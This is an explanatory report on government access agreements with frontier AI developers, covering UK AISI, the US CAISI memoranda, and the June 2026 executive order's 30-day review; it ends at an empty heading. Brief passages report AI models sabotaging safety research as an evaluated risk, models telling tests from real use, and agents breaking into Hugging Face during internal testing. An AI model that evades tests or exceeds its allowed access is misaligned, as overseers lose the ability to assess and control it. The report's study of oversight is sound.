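# Government access agreements with frontier AI developers

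## What is a government access agreement, and why negotiate one in advance?

A government access agreement is a document in which an AI developer agrees in advance to let a government body examine its models, or information about them. Most cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, which power products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Since 2024 the leading developers have agreed to let two small public bodies test these models, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The tests are called pre-deployment testing because they usually take place before the public can use the model. In nearly every case, no law requires the company to take part.

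### What a developer knows and a government does not

An official with an ordinary subscription sees what every customer sees. If the official asks a public model for help growing a dangerous pathogen and it refuses, that shows only that the refusal works against that wording. To learn how much help the model could give without its safeguards (the refusal training, filters and monitoring that stop a released model from assisting with dangerous requests), somebody has to test a version without them, and the developer controls that version. The developer also holds the training data, the results of its own tests and the model weights, which are the learned numbers that anyone who has them can use to run and alter the model. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) conceded that no outsider, governments included, could verify companies' tests of their own models.

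*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) is about people who need evidence on an AI system for a dispute, but its list of what the company has and they lack applies fairly well to governments too. The list includes the model, the data, design documents, usage logs, computing power and in-house engineering tools. The last two are easy to overlook, but a tester who has the model's weights could still lack the chips for a thorough analysis. The paper also warns that access to the model and the data, the focus of most of the debate, is not enough to establish how a system behaves in practice.

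The problem is worse for models that a company uses only internally, a practice called internal deployment. Officials at least know that a public model exists. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), regulators have no independent way to tell which internal systems exist, what those systems can do or what the company does with them. This limits even a legal right to demand code and weights, because a regulator can't send a request to a company that it doesn't know the rule covers.

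Developers could publish more to some extent, but protecting trade secrets is not the only reason to withhold information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that criminals and state actors already misuse AI systems, and that details about a system's weak points would help them break its safeguards. A government needs a confidential channel because some of what it wants to know should not be published.

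Governments mostly want to know about specific dangers, including whether a model can find and exploit flaws in computer networks, whether it could help somebody make a biological or chemical weapon, and how hard its safeguards are to get around. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing beforehand could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The company has the model but probably has a poor idea of where a real weapons programme gets stuck, and the people who do know work for governments and can't tell it. The British founding paper gives this as one of several reasons for a state testing body. In it, ministers complained that developers' own safety research follows no common standard, and added that only governments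 can run tests on national security matters because such tests need very sensitive knowledge.

Governments have also begun to ask how models behave as well as what they can do. In spring 2026, UK AISI published an evaluation of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Around the same time, it published a cyber evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the second model to complete one of its multi-step simulated attacks from start to finish. Another concern is the use of AI to do AI research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that companies report on the capabilities, uses, safety measures and governance of their internal models, including their use in research. A scenario in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) shows why the pace of automated research matters. In it, a model still under development speeds up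 one company's research about tenfold, and the company then hands it a large part of the work. All the dangerous steps happen inside the company, so a government that watched only released products would find out late or not at all.

### Buying, testing, inspecting, stopping

People often run together four quite different relationships between a government and a developer.

A government can buy or use a model as any customer might, but a department that uses a model to answer letters learns very little about whether it can help to attack a power station. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the February 2025 press release that announced a new name for Britain's testing institute, also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. That agreement came from a unit separate from the institute, with a different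 job, though a reader could easily mistake it for a safety deal.

Testing means examining the model itself, often in a form that customers don't get. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) states that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards.

Inspecting the company is a larger undertaking. Inspectors need to find out who can copy the weights, what staff use unreleased models for, and whether anyone reads the alarms. A tester could work with a model for a month without learning any of this. *Frontier AI Auditing* is about assessments of this kind, which rely on non-public information about a developer's safety and security practices.

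Finally, the agreements don't give either testing body the power to stop a release. According to its founding paper, the British institute is not a regulator, will not designate any system as "safe" and takes no responsibility for release decisions. On the American side, NIST writes of "voluntary product improvements", which leaves the decision with the company. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a report from the Associated Press, draws a comparison with cars. The US road safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and then prescribes national standards. CAISI can do something like the crash test, but it can't prescribe anything.

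### Memorandum, contract and legal duty

How binding an agreement is depends on its legal form. A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of what two parties intend to do. Normally neither can enforce it in court, though parties sometimes make individual clauses binding, typically the one on confidentiality. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* records that the first American agreements, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, took this form. A contract contains promises that a court will enforce, usually by awarding money. A legal duty comes from a statute and binds the company whether or not it agrees.

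The practical difference between a memorandum, a contract and a statute is what the government can do when a company refuses. Under a memorandum, it can only complain, privately or publicly, though the company may care a great deal about that. Under a contract, it can sue, which is slow. Under a statute, an authority can impose whatever penalty the statute provides.

Ranking the three by how firmly they bind a developer doesn't show how much access each one gives. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to submit confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but this duty doesn't extend to sending the models themselves. A memorandum that no court would enforce can give testers far more to examine, for as long as the company cooperates.

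### The two institutes and their names

Both testing bodies date from the first week of November 2023, when Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The Biden administration announced an AI Safety Institute inside NIST on 1 November (Akin Gump, *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). Britain launched its own AI Safety Institute the next day, building it out of a Frontier AI Taskforce that ministers had announced that April.

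The summit also produced the testing promises that led to the later agreements, though they were weaker than their reputation suggests. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), leaders of ten countries and the European Union, together with companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. They agreed that testing should happen both before and after release. Governments "will plan to" work together, but no company undertakes to hand over a model. Ministers described the outcome more firmly. In a statement to the UK Parliament, they welcomed commitments from the companies to allow pre-deployment testing by the new institute, and the UK government told the press of a "ground-breaking plan". The companies may have said more at the summit, but the text they put their names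 to states only an ambition.

Both bodies have since been renamed. The British one became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said its work would not change, but the same announcement ruled out a focus on bias, even though biased outputs had been among the institute's stated testing priorities in 2023. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the American body into CAISI on 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, but kept both the voluntary agreements and the testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

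The latest change was to CAISI's name. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered the term "Super Intelligence" to replace "Artificial Intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) was calling CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found some agencies still writing "AI" in December. The task list on the page for NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISI)* is nearly word for word the list from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

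Who controls the American centre probably matters more than its name. Two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported a plan to move three senior officials to the White House. Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department had confirmed any of this in those reports. The centre's budget is better established, at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute gets.

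### The case for negotiating early

Suppose a developer discovers on a Friday evening that an unreleased model can break into systems its engineers had thought secure. The company wants help, and the government wants its specialists to examine the model. Before anyone can run a test, lawyers have to settle who may see the results and who pays if something leaks. If the tests draw on classified knowledge, someone at the company needs a security clearance to learn the results. Engineers have to build a secure connection or find government machines that can run the model. The company also has to trust the government to keep a version without safeguards safe, and that trust is hard to build over a weekend between people who don't know each other.

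Each of these steps can take weeks, even when the parties are willing and there is no emergency. The American record gives a rough idea of the total under these conditions. The Commerce Department announced its institute on 1 November 2023 and the first two memoranda, with companies that had been at Bletchley, on 29 August 2024, almost ten months later. Setting up the institute presumably took much of that time, but a government without a testing body would have to do that too.

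Wasil and colleagues made the general argument in 2024, drawing on counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where officials prepare for events whose form and date they can't predict. They recommend regular interviews with company staff, a hotline staffed by trained people, and inspectors who work inside the company, as in the nuclear industry. They also want written plans that define in advance which events trigger a response, and drills to test those plans. Their tenfold-speed-up scenario is fictional, and they claim only that it is plausible. In it, some employees are alarmed by what they see and would tell the government, but they don't know whom to contact. Naming a contact beforehand is easy, and not having one in an emergency would be a serious problem.

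Early access also gives government evaluators practice. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. A team that has tested a company's last few models has some chance of telling whether an alarming result is a sudden jump or continues a trend, because it has earlier results for comparison, which it would lack if it tested its first frontier model during a crisis.

It is less clear how long the preparation stays useful, because clearances and contacts are tied to individual people, who may leave their jobs. In April 2026 the US government hired a director for CAISI and fired that person within days. The successor resigned a few months later, and the post has had no permanent holder since. A company that built trust with one set of officials may have to start again with the next. This seems to me the best argument for the drills, which would reveal which contacts are out of date.

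### The case against

One worry is that a voluntary agreement will take the place of a law. A government that already has access by consent has less reason to pursue a law, and a company that already gives access can cite the agreement to argue against one. The record is mixed. Britain has no law requiring access, although the government elected in 2024 had promised to regulate frontier development. But California and New York both passed disclosure laws after the first federal memoranda, so the agreements did not stop all legislation. Nobody knows whether Congress would have acted without them.

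Early terms may also be hard to change later. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too soon can entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for proof leave people exposed. An access agreement produces evidence without committing anyone to a rule, but its terms are themselves an early decision, and the companies had to like them enough to sign. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* acknowledges that its own proposals carry the same risk, because developers may treat a suggested minimum as the most they need to do.

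False assurance worries me more than either of these. "Tested by the government" sounds like approval, however often the testers deny it. The tests are also getting harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous capability before release. Publishing test reports would help outsiders judge how much a given test was worth, but in the United States, CAISI stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain systems were performing. Members of Congress began asking why in August 2026. The following month, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a new voluntary safety pact. By early November, the administration had not said how it would check compliance.

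## What do the American agreements of 2024 to 2026 provide?

NIST has announced agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. Almost everything the public knows about the terms comes from two short press releases.

### The memoranda of August 2024

Under the 2024 memoranda, as NIST described them, the institute would receive "major new models" from each company before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also jointly research how to measure a model's capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart.

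Access after release matters because customers use more than a bare model. The product may also include filters, a web browser and a connection to the customer's accounts, and some flaws appear only when these parts work together. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives an example. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and used it to learn how the system was built. It later attacked the released product and reported two security flaws, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. OpenAI calls this an expansion of a partnership that had dealt with cyber, chemical, biological and similar dangers, so the two sides could apparently widen the work without announcing a new agreement.

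### What nobody outside has read

Neither NIST nor the companies appear to have published the memoranda, and no copy seems to have been released under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records.

The closest test of that law involves other documents, on the voluntary testing framework that President Trump ordered in June 2026. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for them and reached an agreement with the government in September. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The memoranda are older and might be easier to get, but the refusal is a discouraging sign.

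Several terms that would matter a great deal in practice are therefore unknown:

- How long before a release the company has to hand over the model. With two days, testers can run automated questions and not much else.
- What makes a new model "major". Developers update their models constantly, and a small update can still add a dangerous skill. When OpenAI signed, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote of testing "our future models", as SC Media reported, which sounds broader but is no more precise.
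- Whether a company has to offer a model that it never intends to sell.
- How either side can leave, how much notice it has to give, and what then happens to any models or data the government holds.
- Who decides whether to publish results, and whether the company can object.

The companies and the government may have settled all of this in detail, or they may have left much of it open, which would suit two parties that expected to get along. Outsiders can't tell which, and the difference would show only when the parties disagreed.

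### Renegotiation and three more companies

The institute existed because of an executive order by President Biden, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The memoranda stayed in place, but in May 2026 NIST disclosed that it had renegotiated them to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's strategy of July 2025. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) said that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", so those two documents are still memoranda. NIST calls the three new documents "agreements" and does not give their legal form.

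Nobody has published the changes, but comparing the two press releases gives some hints. In 2024 the institute wrote about safety risks and ways to mitigate them. In 2026 CAISI wrote about national security and added a new purpose, to help the government understand "the state of international AI competition". Test results can then serve partly as intelligence on how far ahead American companies are.

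The 2026 release also omits the joint feedback with Britain, though this may mean little. In NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), the centre credited its joint research and evaluations with UK AISI. Transformer's article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (summer 2026) mentions a separate memorandum between the two institutes on sharing research and model testing.

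The rest of the May 2026 release describes how the testing works in more detail than the 2024 release did. Some of CAISI's more than 40 evaluations were of advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST does not break down the total by company or by whether the test came before or after a model's release. The evaluations could be long studies of a few model families or quick checks of many versions.

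NIST writes that developers "frequently" supply models without their full safeguards. This describes what companies do but is not evidence that they have promised to do it, so a company that stopped might not be breaking any term of its agreement.

The agreements also support testing in classified settings, where evaluators can ask questions that are secret, such as whether a model can fill in a missing step of a weapon design. However, company engineers without a security clearance may never learn exactly what their model got right, which makes the problem harder for them to fix.

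CAISI's scientists specialise in machine learning and cybersecurity, so for much of this it needs other agencies. It gets their help through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, a group of government experts that the institute set up in November 2024. The first members came from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. CAISI convenes the group, and evaluators from across government may take part in tests and regularly give feedback through it. A company that signs an agreement with CAISI may therefore be giving the Defense Department access too. It is also unknown whether the company can refuse a particular agency.

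NIST adds that the parties drafted the agreements flexibly so that they could respond rapidly as AI advances. This flexibility could help in an emergency, because the parties could try a new kind of test without renegotiating first. It could equally mean that the agreements contain few specific commitments.

According to Transformer, the Commerce Department later in May removed the part of its website that described the three new agreements, without explanation. The bulletin that NIST emailed to its subscribers still contains the opening of the press release.

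### Who has not signed

The Next Web (2026), citing the New York Times, reported in late June 2026 that Meta had not joined an arrangement that its main American rivals had accepted. Meta had released Muse Spark, the first model from its Superintelligence Labs unit, in April. Officials were pressing the company to join, according to Quartz's (2026) summary of the same Times report. Francis Brennan, a Meta spokesperson, said the company was working through the details and hoped "to sign the agreement soon".

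There seems to be no public confirmation that Meta signed an agreement with CAISI. Meta attended a White House meeting in early August, and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the companies present agreed to the new voluntary framework. That framework came out of Executive Order 14409, the June order that invites developers to submit models for up to 30 days before release. Agreeing to it is separate from signing with CAISI and does not make Meta the sixth signatory.

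CAISI doesn't need an agreement to test a model whose weights have been published, because anyone can download it. It published evaluations of such models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. The agreements matter for models whose weights are not public, which include most of the leading American ones.

### Money and people

The value of an agreement to hand over a model depends on what the testers can do with it. Transformer puts CAISI's actual funding for 2026 at about $15 million, made up of its regular $10 million and about $5 million from a two-year, $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund. Some accounts give UK AISI eight times CAISI's money and others nearly six times, depending on whether they count the loan. Both ratios put the British figure between $80 million and $90 million. UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff.

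The quality of CAISI's staff partly makes up for this. Transformer describes the centre as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. Still, OpenAI's and Anthropic's published reports on their mid-2026 models credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. Much of CAISI's work is secret, so it may have found others that could not be published. Outsiders can therefore judge little of its work, and the lack of credits is only weak evidence about its skill.

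Turnover among directors makes the shortage worse. In April 2026, the government removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as director. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, announced the May agreements before resigning, and the head of NIST is now also acting director, ABC News reported in November.

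No statute defines CAISI's role, so an administration can shrink or redirect the centre on its own. In late June, a House committee worked on a bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, that would write the centre's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Some members wanted more, but a procedural rule kept them from exceeding that amount. A broader draft would have authorised $100 million, which would pay for more and deeper tests but wouldn't oblige companies to submit their models.

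### The halt to public reports

On 9 June 2026, the Wall Street Journal published Amrith Ramkumar's report "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow", the original source for most later accounts of limits on CAISI. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, unnamed sources told the Journal that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had directed CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the June executive order. CAISI would continue to test models and share results inside the government.

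The reported motive was concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. That is a fair reason to keep some findings secret, but not to stop publishing altogether. CAISI could publish a summary that leaves out the dangerous details. Its reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security flaws in software they might otherwise have installed.

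People familiar with the matter also told the Journal that some officials believed the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A month earlier, NIST had presented CAISI as industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston did not directly address the pause in her reply to the Journal, but said that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort" to which many agencies contributed.

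Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected to the pause within weeks. In a letter dated 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he backed the work on secure infrastructure but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help outside researchers and companies build better tests, and wanted CAISI and the National Security Agency to work together. The letter predates the questions from Congress that the Associated Press dates to August. The centre still wasn't publishing when the AP reported in November, five months after the pause began.

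### Who runs CAISI

Budd addressed that letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department contains CAISI, received only a copy. In October, Reuters, citing The Information, reported a senior Commerce official's statement that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to co-manage the centre six months earlier, which would be around April 2026. If so, this helps explain Budd's choice of addressees, and White House officials were helping to run CAISI before its reports were halted and before it announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

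The same report covered the plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Cairncross and Kratsios. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI. In November, the AP's anonymous sources described only an informal request to report to a White House office. No order or organisation chart is public, so the exact arrangement is unclear, but both accounts suggest closer White House supervision of the centre.

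Critics quoted by ABC News fear that the White House could alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen. In an emergency, a test result is more useful if it reaches the president's advisers quickly than if it stays in a measurement laboratory, and CAISI has had trouble getting anyone to listen. According to Transformer, CAISI tested Anthropic's newest models in June, days before the government restricted them, but the results seem to have had little influence on the decision.

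But the agreements depend on what companies choose to share. A developer on bad terms with the White House has less reason to give unguarded models to an office that the White House runs, especially when outsiders can't check the office's findings. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre. Its statement pointed instead to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that the president had commissioned from a council of science advisers.

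### What the agreements leave out

CAISI has no veto under the agreements. If a test goes badly, it can only tell the company and the rest of the government. Transformer notes that neither the companies nor other federal agencies are legally required to listen to it.

The companies also have no known duty to delay a launch until testing is finished. Neither press release mentions a minimum testing period or a promise to wait. If CAISI asks for another week and a rival has just released a stronger model, the company can launch anyway. An unpublished clause might call for a delay, but no court would enforce it in an ordinary memorandum.

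A company that breaks its voluntary memorandum with the government faces no penalty under it. When OpenAI signed in 2024, Altman wrote that it was important for such testing to happen at the national level. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* interpreted this as a criticism of SB 1047, a California safety bill that would have penalized violations and was then awaiting the governor's decision. The governor vetoed it a month later. The federal government has other ways to hurt a company that refuses to cooperate, but they come from laws that Congress mostly wrote for other purposes.

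## How does the 30-day review created in June 2026 work?

The CAISI agreements are one way the US government gets early access to models. President Trump created another on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. Section 3 of the order describes a voluntary review for models that are unusually good at hacking (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026).

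According to The Next Web, a tougher draft in May contained a mandatory 90-day review, but Trump cancelled the signing ceremony on 21 May over concerns that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology".

The version Trump signed gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to build a secret test of models' hacking ability and a procedure for developers whose models might reach the test's threshold. The Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments lead the work. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST, and the order doesn't mention CAISI.

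### The classified benchmark and the NSA's decision

Section 3(a) of the order calls for a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models, to measure "advanced cyber capabilities". These presumably include finding unknown software flaws and using them to break into networks. A model that reaches a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", a term the order doesn't otherwise define. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that the threshold is classified too. Officials share it with developers only "as appropriate".

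The decision belongs to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cyber defence agency, but doesn't need their agreement. The wording doesn't make clear whether the director decides where the threshold lies, whether a particular model reaches it, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as both.

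### One model's path through the review

Suppose an imaginary developer, Larch, finishes training a model on 11 January 2027. It plans to give the model to trusted partners, the organisations that get it early, on 18 March and to everyone else on 15 April.

On 18 January, Larch asks the government whether the model counts as covered. Section 3(b) lets developers ask this about models still under development, but nothing requires them to. Larch may not know the threshold, so it may have to guess whether asking is worthwhile. The order sets no deadline for an answer. The NSA presumably can't score a model without running it, so Larch has to provide some access before the designation. But the 30-day limit and the order's protections for confidential information apply only to access after the designation, so Larch would be wise to negotiate separate terms for the earlier access.

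On 8 February, the NSA director designates the model. The order gives Larch no right to appeal or to hear the reasons. If the model had fallen below the threshold, this review would have ended, but CAISI might still have been testing the model under its own agreement. The order has no rule for coordinating the two kinds of testing.

The government's access can begin as early as 16 February, 30 days before the partners get the model. It could also begin on 10 March, because 30 days is a maximum and there is no minimum. The order also doesn't specify what "access" means, so Larch might give the government the weights, a version of the model without safeguards or just an account.

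Larch and the government have to agree on the partners by 18 March, but there is no procedure for settling a disagreement. If the testers find something alarming on 17 March, section 3 gives them no power to extend the review or delay the launch. Larch can still launch the next day, and it can choose how long to wait before the public release.

### When the 30 days end

The order places the government's 30 days of access to developers' models "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners", though many accounts say the 30 days end at public release. The word "other" suggests that the government counts as a trusted partner and gets access first.

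Under the text of the order, the 30-day period ends when a model is released to partners, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it the same way. Axios, however, described access for up to 30 days before models are "released", without saying to whom. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) wrote that models are submitted before public release. The confusion may have an official source, because *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, attributes to a White House fact sheet a version in which the government and the partners both get access up to 30 days before the public.

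In Larch's case, the actual wording means the government's access can start on 16 February, 58 days before the public gets the model on 15 April. If the 30 days ended with the public release instead, the government's access would start on 16 March, only two days before the partners' access. A developer that skips the partner stage has no date to count from. The unpublished framework that officials later wrote may cover this case, and it may count the days differently.

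### Who becomes a trusted partner

The partner stage exists to give defenders time. If a model can find flaws in power grid software, the grid's operator needs to find and fix them before any subscriber can use the model to look for them. The order mentions critical infrastructure as a reason for early access. Section 2 also directs officials to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate.

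The order contains no criteria for choosing partners. The best evidence of how the choice works in practice comes from the Protect Democracy Project's lawsuit. On 30 October the government gave the group an index of the records it was withholding. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the index lists 28 records, nearly all emails, in which AI labs were told which trusted partners were cleared to use a covered model before release. The government says it is withholding them because the names come from confidential customer lists that the Office of the National Cyber Director had received.

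It seems that a lab submits a list of customers and officials approve names from it. If so, a rural hospital that isn't already a customer has no obvious way to become a partner. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) points out that volunteers who maintain widely used open-source software have no visible means of becoming one either. The earliest of the 28 records dates from 25 June, so officials were approving partners five weeks before the framework was ready.

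Early access is also commercially valuable. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that the arrangement could create tiers, with some companies getting the most capable models before their competitors. It is unclear whether foreign governments qualify. When Axios asked about this for *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply.

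### The clause against licensing

Section 3(c) prevents officials from using the section to require a licence, preclearance or permit. Larch could ignore the whole review without breaking any rule in the order.

But the clause limits only section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to issue Anthropic an export-control directive that led to the worldwide suspension of two models. A developer deciding whether to volunteer therefore has to consider what officials could do under those laws if it refuses.

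### The framework of August 2026

The order only told officials to design a framework. On 3 August, a White House official said that the framework had been ready by the deadline. The index from the lawsuit supports this, since it lists a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios. On 4 August, officials presented the framework at a White House meeting to those three companies, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller firms. Attendees told Forlini that there had been talk of a further event, so it was unclear whether the text was final.

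The document is only seven pages long, though it has to cover confidentiality, security, intellectual property and the choice of partners. Much of the detail may be in separate arrangements with each company, or may not exist yet.

Everything publicly known about the framework's contents comes from unnamed sources. Nolan gives the fullest account, reporting that the framework applies to state-of-the-art closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible. The government therefore tests roughly what customers will get, but the company may already have used the model internally for months, and testers find any serious problem when a delay costs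 the most.

During the review, submitted models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and "employees" would have limited access. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the company's own staff. Limiting their access would be a real sacrifice for a developer that relies on its newest model for research, but the word could also refer to government employees.

The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Officials told the companies that the framework might include these models later, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026). The exemption is hard to justify on security grounds. A company can withdraw a closed model after discovering a serious problem, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied, so a check before release matters more for open models. However, a voluntary American review would probably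 not attract the Chinese developers whose open models most worry the U.S. government.

Little has come out since August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found on 10 September that the White House had still not released the text. The October index showed that the government was withholding all 30 records it had found, which run to 60 pages. It is withholding the framework partly under the exemption for classified national security information. This is odd, because in August the White House official had defended the secrecy by saying that documents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Officials may have classified parts of the framework later, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds.

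It is also unclear who is in charge. 高 reported in August that no single official was responsible and that the National Cyber Director and the Treasury and commerce secretaries were leading the work together. There seems to be no public account of what role, if any, the Super Intelligence Force that Trump announced in October has in the review.

### One judge, one kind of danger

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models before the agencies decide. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. The extra step would lengthen a designation stage that already has no deadline, though the federation considers the delay manageable.

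Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI, where the public can question its work. The NSA probably knows more about breaking into networks than any civilian agency does, and tests that draw on its methods have to stay secret. That is a good reason for the NSA to write the tests, but a weaker reason to make its director the only judge. Ropes & Gray notes that foreign developers have another reason to hesitate, since they would be handing their models to an American intelligence agency.

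The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model under the order, although CAISI could still test it for biological risks. The reported phrase "national security risks" may mean that the framework covers more than the order does, but outsiders can't tell without a definition. A review tied to release also comes too late to prevent incidents during development, such as the one in July when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during internal testing.

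The Congressional Research Service says the review could miss even cyber risks if major developers decline to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short. It adds that gathering sensitive details about models and keeping them in federal systems creates a target for attackers.

### The arguments for secrecy and for a voluntary review

The case for a secret benchmark is fairly strong. If the questions were public, a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold, and foreign intelligence services would learn which techniques most worry the NSA. One critic, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. Customer lists are also legitimately confidential.

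The case for keeping the procedure secret is much weaker. Mitchell reports two defences, national security and the fact that the document is still evolving. But agencies often publish drafts, and a description of who submits what, and when, would not help anyone carry out a cyberattack. In a letter of 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump to release the framework. They conceded that some portions might have to stay secret, but argued that rules known only to the largest companies put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. They also want Congress to see the framework before writing its own rules. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to write criteria for trusted partners, and publishing those criteria would address part of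 the complaint without identifying any customers.

Supporters of a voluntary review can point out that officials had a framework in 60 days, while Congress had passed no comparable law. Trump's worry about competitiveness also has some merit, since a mandatory 90-day wait is a long time when developers release new models every few weeks or months.

Some analysts question how voluntary the review is. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology described it as a system of soft compliance, in which companies can't realistically refuse once the White House sees a national security risk. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime". The Anthropic directive supports their view, as does OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6 in June, which OpenAI limited at first to partners the government had vetted.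 But both came before the framework existed, so they are evidence of general pressure on developers rather than of how this review works.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

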